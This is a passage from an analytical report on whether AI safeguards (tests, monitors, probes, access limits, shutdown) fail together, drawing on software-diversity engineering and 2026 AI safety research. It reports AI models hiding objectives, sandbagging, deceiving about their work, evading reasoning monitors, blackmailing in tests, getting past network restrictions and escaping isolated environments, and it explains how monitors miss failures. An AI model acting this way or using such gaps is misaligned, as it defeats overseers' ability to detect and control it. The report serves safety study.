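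The overlap in failures varied widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed 71 tests, and two of the California programs failed all of them too, so a majority vote among the three would have been no better than the Virginia program alone. Yet of the 90 pairs with one imperfect program from each university, 54 had no failures in common. Many of these programs failed so rarely that they would seldom have failed the same test by chance, which weakens this as evidence of independence.

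Voting among programs still reduced failures. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of about 40 in a million for a three-program system, about 17 times better than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million, roughly 40 times lower.

### Were the programs just badly written?

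Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a casual classroom exercise that used students instead of professionals, a small problem and too little testing. Avizienis conjectured that applying the method rigorously would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. The critics also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six flight-control programs, in which testers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found that only one pair of those faults was identical.

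Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, so a low count of identical faults doesn't show that failures are independent. As far as they could tell from the published papers, the UCLA group had never tested for independence. The group's specification was also 64 pages long and laid down many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

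The reply makes a stronger case about independence than about how far the result extends to professional work. It mentions only one participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose program tended to fail on the same inputs as the program of a student who had none. Better support came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs, written using a method similar to UCLA's. The group that analysed that experiment, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected independence.

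Later estimates of the benefit vary widely. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) describe a system that professional programmers built to commercial standards, in which a second program caught about 70% of the first one's failures. In every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several programs were more reliable on average than single programs. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) reports that three programs from the NASA experiment failed together about a quarter as often as one program failed alone, although figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a thirtyfold improvement. In a later flight-control experiment, three programs were about 13 times as reliable as one, or 58 times if the voting system could also correct errors.

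Individual systems varied widely around these averages. Between 60% and 80% of the NASA trios masked every failure, depending on how the system was operating, while about one trio in ten reduced failures by 20% or less. A developer who builds a single system can't tell from the average how much that system will reduce failures.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers can work in complete isolation and still write programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why. For each input *x*, they define θ(*x*) as the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers work independently, the chance that both of their programs fail on that input is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system might receive gives:

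P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second term, the variance, is positive unless every input is equally hard. This is the covariance formula from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* for the case in which the same inputs are hard for both programs. In the earlier example of hard and easy situations, the variance is the 9-percentage-point gap between 16% and 25%.

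Separately written programs can fail together much more often than independence would predict when hard inputs are rare. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, every program handles 99% of inputs correctly, but up to 70% of programs fail on some of the others. A program chosen at random fails 0.58% of the time, and two fail together 0.37% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail only 0.0034% of the time. Adding a second, separately written program therefore prevents only about a third of the failures.

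Bishop describes another way programs can fail together, even if their programmers don't find the same things hard. Suppose a program should raise an alarm if any one of several conditions is true. If it misjudges one condition, its answer is still right whenever another is true, so the mistake shows only when all the others are false. That happens at the same moments for every program, so even unrelated mistakes show up together. The missile task combined many conditions this way, and Bishop thinks it may have been close to a worst case for this effect.

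Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) by letting the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard with one method may then be easy with another. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose the first method fails on 70% of type A inputs and 10% of type B inputs, the second does the reverse, and the two types are equally common. Each method fails 40% of the time, but both fail together only 7% of the time (0.7 × 0.1), compared with 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if their failures were independent.

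Bishop reports a nuclear-protection experiment in which two programs had corresponding faults that never made both programs wrong at once. One fault could only turn a 0 into a 1, and the other could only turn a 1 into a 0.

But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project, because developers seldom know which inputs each method handles badly. Choosing a very different method can even backfire if it is much less reliable, since two programs written with the better method may fail together less often than one written with each. Airbus used diverse software in its flight controls, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separating teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps them catch mistakes in the requirements.

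The question has become practical again because language models make programs easy to write. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started to experiment with producing many versions of a program from one specification. If one model writes all of them from the same prompt, Eckhardt and Lee's version of the formula applies, and the best result to expect on average is that the programs fail independently.

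### The beta factor

Engineers who work with valves, pumps and detectors usually describe dependence with a single number, the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its backups. In the shared-cause model from the start of the report, it is the share of each layer's failures that come from the shared cause.

Suppose a plant has two shutdown channels, each of which fails once in a thousand demands, and beta is 5%. Shared causes then disable both channels 5 times in 100,000 demands (0.05 × 0.001). Separate failures coincide only about once in a million demands, so they barely change the total. The pair fails about one-twentieth as often as a single channel, but about 50 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently.

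Published values of beta vary with the equipment and who collected the data. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites a range of 7% to 40% from older hardware data. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, suggested values between 11% and 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. They had reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the people who ran the equipment. Some installations had no shared-cause failures in certain groups of equipment, while others had many, so a generic value could mislead the operator of a particular plant.

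| Equipment | Beta in the 2013 handbook | Beta suggested by Hauge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 7% | 15% |

Backup equipment at nuclear plants can appear more independent. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, the share of failure events that affect a given number of components. When a motor-driven pump in a pair at a US nuclear plant fails to start, the other fails from the same cause about 1% of the time. The share is about 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris. Across all equipment types in the data, shared-cause events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. This suggests that operators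 can remove shared causes, though separate failures may also have become rarer.

Beta can also change as equipment improves. Littlewood warns that work on individual channels may remove their separate faults and leave the shared ones. In the shutdown example, suppose engineers cut each channel's separate failures by 90% but don't touch the shared cause. Each channel now fails about 14.5 times in 100,000 demands instead of 100. But the pair still fails 5 times in 100,000, so beta has risen from 5% to about 34%.

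Bishop describes a German experiment with reactor software in which 12 of the 104 faults in three programs came from the specification that all the teams worked from. After acceptance testing, 18 faults were left, and 10 of them came from the specification. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the specification faults, which could mislead every team. An AI developer who improves each safeguard separately could likewise leave shared flaws in place if all the safeguards rest on the same wrong idea of how a misaligned AI would behave.

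It is also hard to check that a shared cause of failure is gone. To be 99% confident that the two channels fail together no more than 5 times in 100,000 demands, engineers would need to see about 92,000 demands without a joint failure. To confirm the one-in-a-million rate that independence predicts, they would need about 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

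If the three AI safeguards that each fail 40% of the time had a beta of 5%, they would all fail together 7.7% of the time. This would rise to 11.9% with a beta of 20%, and to 18% with a beta of 40%, the top of Littlewood's range. All three figures are much closer to the 6.4% for independent safeguards than to the 40% for perfectly dependent ones. The same beta raises the joint failure rate by a smaller factor here than in the shutdown example because these safeguards each fail much more often.

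Nobody has shown that AI safeguards have betas in this range. The values could be lower, because a training method and a limit on internet access have less in common than two valves of the same make, or higher, because a misaligned AI might look for ways to make its safeguards fail together.

### When an attacker chooses the input

Eckhardt and Lee's model weights each input by how often it occurs in normal use, but an attacker can find an input that is hard for every program and send it every time, however rare it normally is. The example with two equally common types of input shows how much this matters when the attacker knows how hard each type is for each method, but not which mistakes the actual programs contain.

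| Protection | Chance of failure on a random input | Chance of failure on the attacker's best input |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 40% | 70% |
| Two programs, same method | 25% | 49% |
| Two programs, opposite methods | 7% | 7% |

The attacker nearly doubles the failure rate of two programs that share a method, but cannot raise it for the pair with opposite methods, because every input that is hard for one is easy for the other. Diversity of method therefore helps more against an attacker than against accidents, provided the methods have different weak points.

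An attacker who can test inputs on the actual programs is more dangerous. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, someone sending random inputs would have needed about 1,400 attempts on average to make a single program fail, and about 25,000 to defeat an average system of three. The extra programs would have made the search about 17 times as long, which could give the defenders time to notice it. But once the attacker had found an input that worked, they could have reused it repeatedly, and the system's average failure rate would no longer have been a good guide to how often it failed. An attacker who could read the code might have needed few attempts.

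The same problem affects attempts to measure diversity in computer security. A researcher can run known malware through several antivirus programs and count how much gets past them all, or count the published flaws that two operating systems share. Both methods use real malware or flaws that attackers could exploit, so they are more relevant to AI than records of broken pumps. But the people who wrote the malware may never have tried to beat that combination of programs, and published flaws don't include those that nobody has found or reported. Neither method covers an intruder who uses a different flaw against each system.

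Human attackers also have limits that a very capable AI might not. They need sleep, run out of money, and are usually expert in only a few of the subjects a defence involves. Jia Tan, who planned the XZ backdoor for more than two years, still overlooked a half-second delay. No human attacker has faced defenders who were less able in every respect, so even a long record of diverse defences holding against people couldn't show that they would hold against a superintelligence.

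If an AI were so far ahead of its safeguards that each was almost certain to fail, correlation between the failures would hardly matter, as in the example of safeguards that each failed 99% of the time. The engineering record is most relevant to AIs with a smaller lead. But those AIs might learn to exploit the shared misunderstandings, faulty specifications and hard cases that made engineers' protections fail together.

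## What do current AI systems show about whether safeguards fail together?

To test directly whether two safeguards tend to fail together, a developer could take the cases in which safeguard A failed, measure how often safeguard B also failed, and compare that rate with B's overall failure rate. The more the first rate exceeds the second, the more the two safeguards fail together.

AI developers rarely publish how often two safeguards fail on the same cases. They usually give a success rate for a single safeguard or for the whole stack, and neither shows how much the failures overlap. Measuring the overlap requires running both safeguards on the same cases, knowing which cases were harmful, and recording each safeguard's result on every case. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ask researchers to publish models' answers to individual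 questions alongside their total scores, which would make this kind of analysis possible.

OpenAI now gathers some of the data needed to tell whether its safeguards fail together. Its monitoring starts with activation probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag to an AI reviewer, which reads the model's reasoning and actions, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains that the company does this because it is still studying whether the probes catch unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The sample can reveal misbehaviour that the probes missed and the reviewer caught, but not misbehaviour that both missed.

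### Models that make the same mistakes

Researchers have much better data on exam questions, because the correct answers are known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on about 14,000 from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

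Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models. But models from different companies could still make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often B fails when A has failed. They matter most when one model checks another's answer by working out its own. Suppose the checker also gets wrong half of the questions that the first model gets wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the checker will approve 30% of the first model's mistakes. If they match 33% of the time, it will approve about 17%. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and an error in the answer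 key would make two models that answered correctly appear to share a mistake.

Goel and colleagues start from a measure that is easier to convert into the comparison we want. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, *c*, and the share expected if they were independent, *e*:

error consistency = (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so *e* is 82%. If *c* is 91%, the score is 0.5. The second model then fails on 55% of the questions the first got wrong, compared with 10% of questions overall. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for whether the wrong answers match and how confident each model was.

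Nine models then judged other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. A developer that uses an AI judge as a safeguard should therefore expect it to be weakest at judging models that resemble it.

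*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models' errors on legal questions overlapped heavily but not completely. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 failed on only 1.6%, about a sixth of the best model's failure rate. That is still far more than if their errors were independent, since even if each model failed 40% of the time, 15 independent models would all fail on about one question in a million.

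Models with the right answer were often outvoted. A stack of safeguards can do better than voting if any single objection blocks an action, but the developer then has to deal with every layer's false alarms. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a similar, older result, in which all 37 models failed on only 160 of more than 12,000 hard questions.

### Narrow training that spoils behaviour widely

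Emergent misalignment is evidence that one mistake in training can damage several kinds of good behaviour together. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the results of training Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers in a general test rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. A developer relying on the model both to behave well and to report honestly when it hadn't would have lost some of both protections.

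Attempts to repeat the effect in 2026 have given conflicting evidence about how general it is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a November benchmark paper, describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 models, mainly at the largest sizes. Scores can also change substantially when a different judge marks the same answers, which makes the measurements less reliable.

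Small features of the training data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect and at first found that a handful of good examples removed it almost immediately. Most of that apparent improvement came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The effect is real, but a developer can't assume that it will appear in a given model or that a quick fix has worked.

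The damage is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment spread to many test questions but affected some much more than others. They could predict the pattern from a model's internal activity before the narrow training.

All of this happens inside one layer, the model's training, though bad data could also spoil an AI monitor trained on it. At least one other tool still worked in the Llama experiment. The researchers had found a pattern in the healthy model's internal activity that was associated with honesty. Strengthening that pattern in the damaged model raised its honesty score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, which was higher than before the bad training. Misaligned answers fell only to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so restoring honesty didn't fully fix the misalignment.

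Other repairs can make a later test less useful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a study of three repairs that developers use in production. All three reduced misalignment, but some remained and appeared only in response to triggers, including completely harmless prompts. A test that did not include a trigger would miss this remaining misalignment.

### When one tool finds what another misses

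The best-known search for a planted flaw gives some support to the view that safeguards fail partly independently. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use in training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using techniques that included reading the model's internal activity, provoking it into odd behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, didn't find it.

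At least one method revealed an objective that had stayed hidden in conversation. But the three successful teams all had extra access to the model's internals and training data, so their successes were not independent.

Later exercises have been less encouraging about combining tools. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises AuditBench, a set of 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools that worked through conversation alone beat tools that read the models' internals, and some tools that worked well by themselves failed when an AI investigator used them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team with several kinds of tool couldn't reliably tell those models from honest ones.

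Developers can also combine a probe that reads a model's internals with a monitor that reads its text. How much the probe helps depends on how many of the monitor's misses it catches. Suppose the monitor misses 40 of 100 deceptive answers. A probe that catches only 20 answers halves the number missed if all 20 are among those 40, while a probe that catches 60 adds nothing if they are the same 60 the monitor caught.

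High accuracy can therefore be misleading. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes simple probes on Llama-3.3-70B that, given one deceptive answer and one honest one, scored the deceptive one higher at least 96% of the time. But the deception in those tests was already visible in the text, where a text monitor might have caught it. One group of researchers has proposed a better test, which is to run the same text monitor with and without the probe's scores and measure the improvement. This comes close to showing how often the probe works where the text monitor fails.

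*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on the harder cases, in which a model deceives without putting the deception into words. The probes caught such deception, and they worked well on a model with a hidden goal, where earlier probes had failed. Probes are most valuable in these cases because a monitor that reads only text has little evidence of the deception. The paper also reports that, in direct comparisons, probes have matched or beaten text monitors on several tasks but have given no measurable help to an AI auditing other models.

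According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), detecting different kinds of deception requires different probes, and an earlier probe design often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. A developer who stops every action that any detector flags would block a lot of harmless work if one of the detectors had this flaw.

### Training for the test

A developer can make two safeguards fail together by using the same material for both. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with training and tests. In Anthropic's tests, a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers wrote thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in them. On average, the rate of misbehaviour in the tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI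 reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples it fell to about 1%.

Those scores looked excellent, but training close to the test brought no improvement in separate automated audits. The training had not carried over to new situations, and the test couldn't reveal this because it was no longer an independent check. The audits did reveal it because nobody had trained the model on anything like them. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic has seen the same problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios like those in the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

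Some training did carry over to situations unlike the training itself. In one dataset, the AI gave careful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, rather than facing one itself. Training on about 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of this advice raised test scores as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in an older version of the broad audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

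These gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the gains from different methods added together, so the alignment measures were at least partly independent. However, Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't rule out situations in which a model would choose to take catastrophic action.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, alignment tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Testing therefore caught problems that training had failed to prevent. Managers acted on the result the day before the company's annual developer conference, so commercial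 pressure did not override the test in this case.

OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not fully fix the problems found in these tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes from the company's documentation that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests it was also better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. If a model gets better at evading the monitor and still tends to mislead users, developers have to rely more on the remaining safeguards.

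The other decision, a pause in work on OpenAI's most capable models, followed an incident on 20 September. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models involved. A research model in training was doing a search exercise without access to the live internet, but it got past the restrictions and asked a public chatbot for help. Several safeguards were in place, and not all of them failed.

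| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training reward | Penalised the behaviour correctly, but had not prevented it |
| Network restrictions | Blocked a direct request, but had a gap elsewhere |
| Monitor | Raised an alert within 15 minutes |
| Automatic stop | Did not trigger |
| Staff | Began a review three minutes after the alert and stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after it |

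The details come from IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the first assumption was wrong. This is an example of partial independence between safeguards, although a delay of two and a half hours could be far too long with a more dangerous model.

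The July incident involving Hugging Face, by contrast, began during cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, according to Diario TI. Because the monitors were off, the incident doesn't show that they failed when the models escaped their isolated environment. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running, and they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The replay is good evidence that the monitors can detect that kind of behaviour, but it doesn't test whether agents could evade them while they were running.

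Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI has since introduced a central system that can halt a model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and the monitor can trigger the halt itself, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If the central system breaks down, it blocks all requests to frontier research models. But the monitor won't trigger a halt for behaviour it can't recognise, so the two shouldn't count as separate layers against that behaviour.

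A model can also disable a layer by accident, so that a misunderstanding in one layer removes another. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that turned off security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, also covered the alerts.

### Failures that nobody caught

Developers can study only the failures they know about, which makes safeguards look more complementary than they are. Suppose a model commits 100 harmful acts. Each of two monitors misses 40 of them, including 25 that both miss. The developer's records will contain only the other 75: 45 that both monitors caught, 15 that only the first caught and 15 that only the second caught.

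In those records, the second monitor caught every act that the first one missed. It therefore appears never to fail when the first one does, but it actually fails in 62.5% of those cases (25 out of 40). The developer could try to estimate the number of unseen acts the way wildlife researchers estimate a fish population from two overlapping catches. That calculation gives 15 × 15 / 45, or 5 unseen acts, instead of 25. The estimate is too low because it assumes that the monitors fail independently, and the developer was trying to find out whether they do.

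Outsiders sometimes discover incidents that are missing from the record. Mint reports that organisations including the Australian government and the United Nations discovered that OpenAI's agents had gained access to their websites. In late September OpenAI was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*. Nobody knows how many similar incidents have gone unnoticed.

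Successful safeguards also hide information. If an access limit blocks an action, the developer doesn't learn whether the monitor would have caught the consequences. OpenAI acknowledges that its blocking safeguards limit what it can learn about how models would behave without them. One way around this is to cause failures on purpose. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to provoke misbehaviour, then uses what they find to check whether its other safeguards would detect and contain it. This could provide the missing information, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour the auditors manage to provoke.

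The case that worries pessimists most is a model working deliberately against all its safeguards, and no tested model is known to have done that. The models that took the exams had no reason to get a wrong answer past another model. The models in the auditing games had flaws that people had planted, and didn't choose their own plan for escaping detection. The research model in September was trying to finish a search task. It sent 19 messages to a public chatbot, and an alert followed within 15 minutes. A model trying to stay hidden might have sent only one message, or waited until it knew what the monitor would flag.

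## Do safeguards fail at different capability levels or all at once?

A safeguard that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. If safeguards fail at different levels of capability, developers could see the first one fail while the others still worked, and they would have some time to repair it or stop building stronger models. If all of them fail at about the same level, developers may have no time to do either.

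### A threshold for each safeguard

In the simplest version of this idea, each safeguard works until AI capability passes a certain threshold, and fails from then on. If the thresholds differ, the failures are staggered. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is a convenient measure of capability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on it, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The best score has recently been rising by about 14 points a year.

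Suppose a developer has four safeguards with the following thresholds, which are invented.

| Safeguard | Threshold | Time until the next one fails, at 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 180 | 9 months | 4 months |
| Monitor | 190 | 13 months | 6 months |
| Access limits | 205 | 17 months | 9 months |
| Shutdown procedure | 225 | n/a | n/a |

The last safeguard fails a little over three years after the first at the recent pace, and about 19 months after the first at twice that pace.

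Developers can also raise the thresholds by improving their safeguards, which makes the pace of AI progress matter even more. Suppose that once the tests fail, the developer raises the monitor's threshold by 10 points a year. At the recent pace, AI closes the 10-point gap by 4 points a year, so the gap lasts two and a half years. At twice the pace, AI closes it by 18 points a year, so it lasts less than seven months, a reduction of more than three-quarters.

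Safeguards can fail at different capability levels and still be dependent. In this model, whenever the access limits have failed, the tests and the monitor have failed too. This is the worst case of dependence described at the start of the report, where the safeguards together are only as good as the best one. The weaker safeguards are useful here mainly because their failure gives warning. So two people could agree that safeguards are perfectly correlated in this sense and still disagree about the danger, if one expects years between failures and the other expects them all at once.

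### The sharp left turn

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* gives the best-known argument that safeguards will fail all at once. He expects that an AI will at some point start to work well far outside its training, mastering fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He thinks its alignment will prove shallow and fail as its capabilities leap.

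In his illustration, an imaginary company trains an AI to pursue goals that its operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from games, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. Everything goes well until the turn. Then the AI starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceiving people when that is useful.

Soares argues that many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about thinking accurately and getting things done, because those lessons help with almost any goal. He sees nothing comparable pulling the AI's goals towards the ones its developers want. Almost any goal also gives the AI a reason to survive, which works against its training to accept shutdown. The AI needn't rewrite itself for this to happen, since humans outstripped the other animals without redesigning their own brains.

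This argument applies to only some safeguards. Accepting shutdown, avoiding side effects and answering honestly all come from training, so if they fail together, only one layer has failed. Tests would be misleading too, and Soares expects good results before the turn to create a false sense of security. But access limits and outside monitors would fail at the same time only if the leap in capability were also large enough to beat them. In the invented example, a single leap past all four thresholds would have to cover at least 45 points, or more than three years of progress at the recent pace.

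A commenter on Soares's post raised another doubt about the timing, arguing that an AI might acquire scientific skill long before it pursues goals coherently, even if both have the same underlying structure. The commenter pointed out that matter and energy are equivalent, but learning to harness huge amounts of energy didn't let people create huge amounts of matter. Soares explains why capability and motives might diverge, but he doesn't establish how quickly that would happen.

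People also disagree about whether steady progress so far should reassure anyone. In an exchange on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the sharp left turn argument, a commenter expected capabilities to grow fairly smoothly, so that developers could learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing from its training. Another participant replied that this amounts to saying that there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet. That reply is a little unfair, because small steps give developers more chances to notice problems. But the commenter conceded that this reasoning could fail if AIs began improving themselves, especially without a human involved.

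Soares expects little further warning, because most of the early evidence he would expect has already appeared. He admits that this is inconvenient, since sceptics are likely to remain sceptical until it is too late. He says he could change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain levels of capability without a turn. He doesn't specify those levels, so it is hard to say whether the models of 2026 count against his view.

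### One general ability or many?

Safeguards might also fail close together without a sudden leap in capability if one underlying ability drove all the skills needed to beat them. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and in statistical comparisons a single general factor accounts for most of the differences in scores.

Even with a general factor, thresholds can sit at different levels of ability, just as a growing child can reach the door handle years before the top shelf. Skills can also develop at different times. If general ability varies across models with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each skill departs from it independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, general ability explains 90% of the variation in any one skill. But the difference between two skills in the same model still has a standard deviation of about 7 points, which is six months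 of progress at the recent pace. Among the leading models of a single year, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 5 points, and it would then explain just half of the variation in any one skill.

Models' abilities are uneven even within one kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. But the delay between gaining one ability and gaining another may sometimes be short. The same source reports that between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. If the rate on the shorter tasks rose steadily, it passed 35% in about July, so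 the agents were only about three months behind on the longer tasks.

Different safeguards depend on the AI lacking different skills. A model has to recognise a test to get past it. It has to plan without writing the plan down, or disguise what it writes, to get past a monitor that reads its reasoning. It may need to find a software flaw or persuade someone to help to get past access limits.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has some of these skills and others only in part. thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that it is much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models, but its reasoning is still readable by default. When it has a motive, it can often defeat a monitor that reads its reasoning, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. So even after the model became hard to test, such a monitor might still give some protection against plans that need a lot of thought.

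### Oversight that weakens at different rates

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the AI under supervision becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tried to stop a "Houdini" from escaping its oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If *G* is the Guard's score in a game and *H* is Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is:

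P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard 400 points behind therefore wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating skill in each game to general ability and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group through discussion | 13.5% |
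| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate is less of an exception than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. At this gap none of the four methods offers much protection, but they weaken in different ways as models improve. In Debate, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than Guards did. More capable attackers wrote working backdoors more often but were no better at hiding them, so this part of their advantage might stop growing once nearly all their backdoors work.

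The Elo formula shows how safeguards can fail at different capability levels without having sharp thresholds. Suppose two monitors each start with a 91% chance of catching an attack. For every point of general ability an AI gains, it gains 2 points of skill at beating the first monitor but only half a point at beating the second. After the AI has gained 200 points of general ability, the first monitor catches 50% of attacks and the second catches 85%. After 400 points, the first catches 9% and the second 76%. A developer who kept measuring both monitors would see the first decline well before the second.

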